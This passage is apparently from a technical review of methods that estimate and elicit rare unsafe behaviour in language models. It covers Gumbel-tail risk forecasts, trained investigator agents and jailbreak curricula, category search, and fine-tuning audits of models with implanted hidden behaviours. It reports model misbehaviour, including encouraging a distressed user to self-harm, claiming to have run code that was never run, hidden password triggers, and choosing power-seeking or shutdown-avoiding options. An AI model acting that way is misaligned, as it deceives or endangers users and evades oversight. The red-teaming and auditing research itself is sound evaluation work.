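An average failure rate is not enough to predict what happens when a user keeps trying. Suppose 1% of answers to a set of harmful requests are unsafe. If every request has the same 1% rate, 100 tries will succeed on 63% of them. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, 100 tries will succeed on 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by treating the success rate θ as something that varies from request to request. It makes a few attempts on each request and fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results. If the fitted curve has parameters α and β, and B is the mathematical function of the same name, the expected share of requests that succeed within N tries is

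ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

This is the at-least-one formula averaged over requests. It extrapolates to more tries on requests like those tested, and its accuracy depends on how well the Beta curve describes the smallest values of θ. A few attempts give very little information about those values.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for much rarer answers, those with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. By the 3/N rule, ruling out probabilities in that range would take between 300,000 and three billion samples in which the answer never appears.

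Angell and colleagues get further with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that samples from a different distribution and then corrects for the difference. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, sample k answers from it and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

p̂(x) = (1/k) Σ_i h(y_i) × P_original(y_i | x) / P_unsafe(y_i | x)

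Here h is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, based on about ten harmful answers in every 100 samples from the unsafe version. The unsafe version must stay close to the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the original take over after the first few tokens.

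Their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. But it shows that proponents of sampling accept artificial distributions if the evaluator knows the probabilities and can correct for the distortion. Novelty search and MAP-Elites don't allow this correction, because nobody knows how likely a user would be to send the prompts in the archive. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the statistical approach from estimating how likely rare answers are to exploring what they have in common, which is also one purpose of an archive.

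Angell and colleagues also found that a precise rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rates for similar prompts. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in public use therefore has to estimate how the rate varies across prompts.

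### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

That is what Jones and colleagues set out to do. They assume that a developer can test m queries and that users will later send a much larger number, n, drawn from the same distribution. Each query x_i has an elicitation probability p_i, and they forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries: max p_i
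- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ: P(p_i > τ)
- aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers every query once: 1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

The three measures can differ widely. If 500,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also 1 in 100,000 and no query produces the behaviour regularly, but the aggregate risk is 99%.

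All three depend on the riskiest queries, most of which the evaluation set is too small to contain. To extrapolate to them, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other records, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution. If it applies, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

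ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. One query in n scores above the level at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for n queries is

Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and the matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))). They call this the Gumbel-tail method. The reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution rather than one of the other two is an analogy. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles optimisation, and the logarithm of a language model's training loss falls in a similarly regular way with more optimisation.

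In an example with invented numbers, a test of 1,000 queries gives a tenth-highest elicitation probability of 0.001 and a highest of 0.01, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. Roughly one query in 100 exceeds the tenth-highest score, and roughly one in 1,000 exceeds the highest. Extending the line gives the last two rows.

| Number of queries n | Score Q_ψ(n) | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
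|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.010 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.129 (forecast) |

No query in the test produced the behaviour more than 1% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce it about 13% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a Claude model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling would require generating thousands of answers.

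The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the simpler log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all of them. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

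The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

For behaviour frequency, the researchers made forecasts only where almost no query in the evaluation set had crossed the threshold. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

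Since a model can give the same information in many different sentences, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the evaluation set would remain the worst. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were much higher to begin with, which makes them easier to predict.

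Another experiment tested propensities by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions, each with one option in which an AI system sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. The researchers used about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for ordinary uses such as sales and medicine. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged or otherwise combined answers over sets of ten questions.

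The forecasts can also help a search. With a fixed budget, a red-teamer might use an expensive model to write a few good attack queries or a cheap one to write many worse ones. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Where the extrapolation breaks down

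Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that a small set may not reach far enough into the tail for the points to fall on a straight line. Their simulated deployments were also small enough to test directly, unlike real ones.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one test, chosen to illustrate a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050 gave a forecast that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

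Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The third and most serious cause is a rare kind of prompt that users send but the evaluation set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real prompts will include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. This may explain why the two sets of results differ, since Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries on a substance from one set of instructions, and real users are much more varied.

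Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line. A light version of this training cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and left the model almost unchanged. They warn that a model may learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer.

All of these methods assume that the evaluator samples from the same distribution of prompts that the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues suggest using past conversations or a small public trial, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for new models. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack, and the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different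 worst cases once the number of prompts is large enough. A developer therefore can't show that an estimate is reliable just by showing that the test prompts resemble real ones overall.

Sampling more answers to ordinary questions doesn't rule out behaviour that needs a specific trigger. A million clean answers to ordinary questions put the average failure rate on such questions below about 3 in a million, but a password-locked model could pass the same test and still comply every time someone typed the password.

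## The case for trained investigators and fine-tuning

Sampling finds a behaviour only if it happens to appear, and an archive spreads effort over a whole grid. A third group of researchers prefers more targeted methods. Evaluators who can describe a bad behaviour can train a second model to write prompts that elicit it. If the concern is ordinary users, evaluators can search over the kinds of question such users ask. If the behaviour depends on a trigger nobody would guess, as in a password-locked model, they can fine-tune the tested model instead of changing the prompts.

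Evaluators often know which behaviours they are looking for. Anthropic released Bloom with tests for four behaviours, including self-preservation and instructed sabotage, and compared 16 leading models on them. Targeting specific behaviours is less useful for finding failures that nobody has thought of.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call the second model an investigator. Given a description of a behaviour, it writes a prompt meant to elicit that behaviour. In the simplest version the behaviour is an exact string y, and the investigator must produce a prompt x that maximises p(y | x), the target's probability of writing that string. A fresh search for every string would be slow, so they train one investigator on many strings, and it can then write prompts for strings outside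 its training set.

Running a model once gives its answer to a prompt, but finding a prompt that produces a given answer is hard. Li and colleagues therefore ran the target model on ordinary prompts, recorded its answers, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. After this supervised stage, the investigator's prompts are on the right subject but don't reliably produce the given answer. The investigator then writes several prompts for each answer, and direct preference optimisation shifts it towards those that make the answer more likely.

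Many behaviours have no fixed wording, so a rubric replaces the string. The rubric can be a question, such as whether the answer supports the myth that the colour red angers bulls. One model writes an answer that satisfies the rubric, and the investigator looks for a prompt that makes the target give that answer. Training the investigator directly on the judge's score worked much worse.

With 25 candidate prompts per behaviour, the investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. After the supervised stage alone, it succeeded on 42%. An older method that edits prompts token by token had scored 56%, but on another model and a different set of requests. A third method had also reached 100%, but the investigator has the advantage that its prompts are short and written in natural language.

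Li and colleagues also tried the prompts on other models. They worked on 98% of the requests with a larger Llama model, and on up to 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The supervised stage had used real conversations, which may include attacks that people wrote. When the researchers used synthetic conversations instead, success fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude, but stayed at 100% on the original target. Much of the transfer to GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have come from human attacks in the training data.

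In a test on 3,600 common misconceptions, the full method got the target to support 85.2% of them, compared with 81.7% after the supervised stage alone. Both baselines were earlier stages of the same pipeline, so the result doesn't show how many of these errors ordinary questions on the same subjects would have produced. The same Llama model was both target and judge.

### Rewarding prompts that almost work

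Reinforcement learning with a judge works poorly for rare behaviours. Suppose an investigator's best early prompt brings out the behaviour once in 100,000 answers. A few dozen answers to that prompt will almost certainly all score zero, and so will the answers to every worse prompt. The scores then can't be used to tell which prompts are closer to working.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a substitute reward called the propensity bound, or PRBO, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the reward is a mathematical lower bound and that the answers come from a separate proposal model. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe the proposal model as a version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily.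 The reward combines the judge's scores for the proposal model's answers with a correction for how likely the original target was to write them.

A bound with these two parts follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms. Let p be the target's distribution over answers, q the proposal model's, and S a judge's score between 0 and 1. Then

ln E_{y∼p}[S(x, y)] ≥ E_{y∼q}[ln S(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)]

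The left side is the logarithm of prompt x's average score on the real target. The right side needs samples only from the proposal model. Suppose every answer from the proposal model shows the behaviour fully (S = 1). If each answer to one prompt is a million times less likely under the target than under the proposal model, the right side is −13.8. If each answer to another prompt is 100,000 times less likely, it is −11.5. Ordinary sampling would give both prompts a score of zero, but the bound favours the second.

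Angell and colleagues' importance sampling uses the same ratio of probabilities as PRBO, but averages the ratios themselves and so estimates the true rate. PRBO averages their logarithms, which vary less but can make the result far too low. If half of the proposal model's answers are 10 times less likely under the target and the other half are a billion times less likely, the behaviour's true rate is at least 5%, but PRBO gives a lower bound of only 1 in 100,000. A low value may therefore mean only that the proposal model shows the behaviour in ways the target never would, though a high value is still evidence that the target has it.

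According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained investigators to write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Schwettmann describes one case in which a simulated user seemed anxious and depressed, and a Qwen model encouraged them to injure themselves. The case shows that the model can give such advice to a plausible user, but not how often it does. Schwettmann says that the likelihood of such situations in real use needs to be measured separately, using either user data or simulated users.

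Transluce's later catalogue, *WeirdChat*, covers more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models. Chowdhury and colleagues found them with two methods. One evolves prompts towards a behaviour using access to the model's internals, and the other writes and tests prompts in bulk without that access. People reviewed the results, and a language model revised the judge's rubric until the judge's verdicts matched the reviewers'. The researchers then estimated how often each behaviour occurs from many new answers to the prompts.

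Burzyński and colleagues tested PRBO against their own alternative, which they call a curriculum of models. They fine-tuned a copy of the target so that it rarely refused, trained the investigator against that copy, and restored the refusals in steps as the investigator improved, ending with the original target. In the third method, they trained the investigator against the original target throughout. All behaviours were answers to dangerous requests. For the single-behaviour runs, the researchers chose behaviours that an untrained investigator had failed to elicit in thousands of attempts. They paired four behaviours with each of three targets, for 12 combinations.

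| Training method | Trained on one behaviour: combinations with at least 1% success, after rounding | Trained on eight: success on 39 new behaviours, Gemma 4 31B | The same, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target only | 1 of 12 | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| PRBO | 1 of 12 | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum of models | 10 of 12 | 44.2% | 54.3% |

PRBO did best when the investigator trained on several behaviours at once, and almost always failed when the investigator trained on only one. In many of the failed runs, the investigator was still refusing to write attack prompts at the end of training. Removing those refusals beforehand helped in only one of three runs. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that easier behaviours may act as a natural curriculum for harder ones, which would explain why training against the original target worked so well on gpt-oss-120b. They used a different kind of proposal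 model from an earlier Transluce study, so the single-behaviour failures may not occur with other versions of PRBO.

The success rates also depend on the judge. Other judge models matched its pass-or-fail verdicts only 78% to 90% of the time, and the same judge matched its own verdicts 93% of the time when it scored the answers again.

### Searching over kinds of question

A trained investigator can still produce prompts so finely tuned that no user would send them, which is the objection Jones and colleagues raised to search in general. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which Erik Jones co-authored, presents a method meant to avoid this. The method searches for categories of question, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. If a model misbehaves across a whole category, the exact wording matters less, and some user will eventually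 ask a question of that kind.

They collected 1.4 million user queries from public datasets and had a language model describe each one by ten attributes covering its topic, tone, style and format. From these they trained one model to write realistic categories and another to write realistic queries within a category. To score a category c, they write k = 16 queries x_i, collect the target's answers y_i and average the scores r from a reward model trained to recognise violations of one principle:

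R(c) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1..k} r(x_i, y_i)

The 12 principles come from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. They include not being sexist, not encouraging illegal behaviour and not claiming to have a body.

Two algorithms search for high-scoring categories. Category-Level RL trains the category writer by reinforcement learning but keeps the query writer fixed, so the queries still resemble real ones. Query-Category Iteration, which involves no training, keeps the five worst query-answer pairs found so far, asks a language model what their queries have in common and uses the answer as a new category. It then tests queries from that category, from parts of its description and from random categories, and updates the five pairs.

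The baseline draws random categories from the same category writer and keeps the best one. Rahn and colleagues compare this to "simulating a deployment". Each method could send the target 102,400 queries, enough for the baseline to try 6,400 categories. The researchers tested three principles on four models and all 12 on Llama-3.1-8B, with three runs each. The table shows the range of the best category's average score across the four models.

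| Principle | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | 1.5 to 2.9 | 10.2 to 11.7 | 9.9 to 10.9 |
| No support for illegal activity | −2.7 to −1.6 | 1.9 to 3.2 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.7 to −0.9 | 2.2 to 4.8 | 2.7 to 5.3 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling in every setting, including all 12 principles on Llama. Query-Category Iteration improved faster when few queries were available. This is direct evidence that search can beat sampling from a realistic distribution when both use the same number of queries to the target. Neither algorithm uses a quality-diversity archive.

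The scores don't measure how many more answers break the principle, though. The reward model was trained on comparisons, so a gap of d between two answers' scores gives a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that a judge would call the higher-scoring one worse. The smallest gap between random sampling and either algorithm is about 2.7, which gives 94%, so the algorithms' answers are clearly worse.

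A larger reservation is that this comparison allowed queries that openly asked for bad behaviour, and Rahn and colleagues say many of the violations look like ones adversarial users would elicit. To find failures on innocent questions, they repeated the searches with a filter that gives the lowest score to queries asking for a violation. They report examples from seven models but don't compare these searches with random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. Claude Sonnet 4, asked in Chinese for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival, described childhood memories as its own. The first is plainly a failure, but the second could be a reasonable way to write the essay.

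Categories can also become too narrow. Category-Level RL tends to add attributes as it goes, sometimes reaching ten or more. If each of ten attributes applied independently to one query in five, only about one query in ten million would fit them all. Even if the model committed a violation in every answer to those queries, the violation would be rare in use, so an evaluator still needs to know how much real traffic falls into the category.

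### Changing the weights

All these methods find a behaviour only by finding a prompt that triggers it. Kane and colleagues avoid that with limited-parameter fine-tuning. They train the tested model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Updating all of them can teach the behaviour even to a model that never had it, and updating too few teaches nothing. Between these extremes, a model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily. The measure is

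R(p) = (judge's score after training a fraction p) / (judge's score after training all)

A value near 1 means the small update was enough. The auditor compares the value with those for similar models that lack the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model.

In the most controlled test, Kane and colleagues built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one fault, such as sycophancy or failing to mention risks. The fault appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each version had a control model trained to behave well under the same prompts. Ten standard attacks brought out the faults equally often in the faulty models and their controls. The researchers then fine-tuned 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that did not mention the trigger, after which every faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its control did.

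They also tested seven models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. For these models, the training examples were related to the implanted behaviour but were not direct examples of it. For a model that opposed AI regulation, for instance, the examples were arguments for releasing advanced AI quickly. The remaining tests used behaviours that nobody had implanted. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, as the *WeirdChat* search had found.

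| Model and behaviour | Comparison | Share of parameters that separated them |
|---|---|---|
| Five faulty versions of Qwen3-8B | Their controls | Mostly 3–10%, but 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven AuditBench models | Qwen3-14B | Clearest at 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B, distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B, distress | Answering in Greek; mentioning birds | 5% (the others needed at least 25%) |
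| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, false claims about code | Angry outbursts; recommending hard drugs | 5% (R = 0.64, against 0.00 for both others) |

The method distinguished the expected model or behaviour in each of these tests, but Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. They chose the AuditBench models partly because those models showed their faults clearly, which makes detection easier. The best share of parameters also varied between tests, and an auditor who tries several shares and counts any gap as a detection will get more false alarms. When the five faulty models served as one another's controls, the method identified four of the faults. It missed laziness because no model, not even the one that was already lazy, learned that behaviour well from a small update.

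In a broad audit, where the model lacks most of the suspected behaviours, false alarms could outnumber real finds, just as a judge's mistakes do when a behaviour is rare. The auditor could not easily check the flagged behaviours, because the method doesn't reveal what triggers them.

### What the methods need

Each method requires something that drawing samples from a model does not.

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | Access to the tested model | What remains unknown |
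|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator trained on strings or rubrics | The behaviour, as text or a rubric | Probabilities of chosen texts, during training | How often users send such prompts |
| PRBO | A rubric and a proposal model | Probabilities of the proposal model's answers | The same |
| Curriculum of models | A rubric | Weights | The same |
| Category search | A principle and a large set of real queries | Answers only | Failures outside the categories found, and each category's share of traffic |
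| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Examples of the behaviour and a comparison | Weights, or possibly a fine-tuning service | The trigger and how often it occurs |

### Can the investigator collapse too?

Supporters of diversity search can reply that a trained investigator is also optimised to score well, and may settle on one strategy. Tava's attackers did, and so did the investigators that Li and colleagues trained to elicit ordinary web text. Preference training raised their average elicitation score from −1.23 to −0.92, but reduced the entropy of their prompts from 0.90 to 0.40. In some runs, the investigator mostly prompted the target to repeat the string.

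Their remedy is to train a series of investigators and to penalise each one for prompts that its predecessors would probably have written:

reward(x, y) = ln p(y | x) − λ ln p_earlier(x | y)

Here p_earlier is a weighted average of the earlier investigators, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to novelty search, with the earlier investigators in place of the archive. Later rounds found other strategies, such as opening with a topic heading that leads naturally into the string. Together, the four rounds had an entropy of 1.43. The best of several prompts from the combined set scored −0.53, compared with −0.62 for the first round alone.

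Variety raised the success rate on the misconceptions only slightly, from 83.7% after the first round to 85.2% for the combined investigators. Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised it to 93%, but that allowed 75 tries per misconception instead of 25, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries.

The other methods also narrow their searches. Burzyński and colleagues normally penalise an investigator for drifting too far from its starting point. Without that penalty, two of three runs ended with almost no variety in their prompts, although they scored about as well. Even with the penalty, separate runs on different behaviours arrived at similar strategies. In Rahn and colleagues' experiments, the queries from Category-Level RL grew more alike as the categories became more specific. Query-Category Iteration quickly settled on an area that depended heavily on its random start, so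 each run consisted of 15 separate searches.

An investigator that has collapsed to one reliable strategy is enough to show that a model can produce a behaviour. It is a poor test of whether a fix has worked, because a model trained to resist that strategy may still be vulnerable to others. When researchers need more than one strategy, some train attackers for variety as well as success.

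## Does post-training remove behaviours or only make them rare?

Searching for hidden behaviour makes sense only if post-training leaves it in the model. Supporters of diversity search also assume that diversity collapse helps hide unsafe behaviour. The mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests that training makes behaviours rarer without erasing them, but it sets no limit on how rare they become. Experiments show a large loss of diversity, although researchers have measured it almost entirely on harmless tasks.

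### The optimum of KL-regularised training

In many forms of reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the output distribution of the model in training, π_base is the distribution it started from, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could take on any distribution at all, the best one would be

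π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why, because it becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change ln Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

The formula fixes the relative odds of any two answers a and b, because Z cancels:

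π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_base(a) / π_base(b)] × exp((r_a − r_b) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that ordinary differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and one earns 1 more unit of reward than the other. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the better answer ends up 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. With a very weak penalty of β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 produces the same 22,000 to 1 ratio.

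The objective therefore rewards concentration, and even a training algorithm that worked perfectly would produce it. In an earlier version of the paper, GX-Chen and colleagues call the objective "by construction, non-diverse" under common settings. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same problem.

In many tasks, every correct answer gets the same reward. The relative probability of any two correct answers is then the same under the optimal policy as in the base model, whatever the value of β. If the base model writes one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, unless developers change the rewards to favour rare good answers.

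The formula also implies that any answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The same is true of whole kinds of answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that if every answer of one kind gets at least Δ more reward than every answer of another kind, post-training multiplies the odds of the first kind over the second by at least exp(Δ/β). As an invented example, suppose a base model answers a request harmfully 20% of the time, and every harmful answer gets exactly 1 less reward than every harmless one.

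| Penalty strength β | Ratio between two equally likely answers | Harmful answers after training | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 8.4% | about 34 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 3.3% | about 90 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 in 88,000 | about 264,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million to 1 | 1 in 1.9 billion | about 5.8 billion |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 1 in 10⁴⁴ | about 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

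The harmful answers still have a nonzero probability in every row. At β = 0.1 a determined evaluator could find one by sampling, but at β = 0.01 they are too unlikely for anyone to find that way. Knowing that a behaviour is possible is therefore of little use to an evaluator without an estimate of its probability.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately. A behaviour may be almost impossible to elicit on one prompt and common on another, for example because the reward model fails to detect it on the second. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves a stronger result within a theoretical framework. If a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, and the probability rises with the length of the prompt. Training that weakens a behaviour without removing it therefore can't make a model safe against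 deliberate attacks. The proof shows that such prompts exist, but not that an evaluator could find them.

### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the model that training would produce if the model could represent any distribution and training continued until the objective stopped improving. Real post-training meets neither condition, and much of it uses a different objective.

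Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of an example answer to each prompt. As Dierking and colleagues note, the perfect solution gives that answer a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0. Some developers, including those of the Olmo 3 models, also run reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The objective then contains only the reward, so its optimum gives zero probability to any answer that scores below the best. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to collapse to maximising expected reward. On that account, a KL penalty counteracts this tendency without removing it, and works only if developers tune it carefully.

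In practice, training never reduces a behaviour's probability to zero, because a language model computes a finite score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function whose results are always positive. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that every answer that the generation rules permit therefore keeps some probability, but many correct answers are so unlikely that no sample of realistic size contains them. In the paper's tests, reinforcement learning made more questions unanswerable in practice than it made answerable.

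Reinforcement learning also acts only on answers that the model produces during training. If a harmful answer comes up once in 88,000 samples and the developer draws eight answers per prompt, the answer will hardly ever appear in training and receive a low reward. So the direct pressure against a behaviour weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer.

A model can also end up narrower than the formula predicts. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the objective is the share of correct answers minus β times the divergence from the base model. If β is small, the ideal result is close to the base model's own mix of correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model can't reproduce this mix exactly, but can easily learn to write one correct answer every time. Suppose a varied model is right 95% of the time and has a divergence of 1, while a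 repetitive model is right 99.9% of the time and has a divergence of 10. The repetitive model scores higher once β falls below about 0.005, because its small gain in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for its larger divergence. The paper's prediction is qualitative and doesn't specify the β at which a given model would collapse.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a model loses at each stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a saved copy, or checkpoint, from every stage of post-training. The study compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from it along three lines of training:

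- **Think** (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. It starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning and repeats that stage with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed here too.
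- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The 15 tasks covered summarising, coding, reasoning, following instructions, creative writing and questions of value, and most had about 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning. Like Tava, they measured variety by the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how this measure changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

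| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The researchers also calculated the effective number of different meanings, which they call modes, among the 16 answers. This number fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On school mathematics problems, it was only 1.3 for the final Think model, so drawing 16 answers revealed little more than drawing one.

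The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, probably because its examples came from only two models. The Instruct model's training had already included Think's 62% loss, and a second round of fine-tuning on broader examples reduced the loss to 38%. Variety can therefore return with further training, although the measurements don't show whether the original answers came back.

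Think and Instruct ended with similarly little variety, so the choice of examples seems to have affected when it disappeared more than how much was left. The comparison can't prove that the examples were the cause, since Instruct started from a partly trained Think model. It also covers only one model family at one size.

None of the three lines had a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Think gained a little variety in that stage and the other two lost a little, so training without the penalty doesn't always make variety collapse, at least in training runs of this length. But RL-Zero may have kept most of its variety partly because training changed it so little. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

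### Varied wording and similar meaning

On creative writing, the final Think model's stories varied more in wording than the base model's but less in meaning. An index of distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A judge model preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

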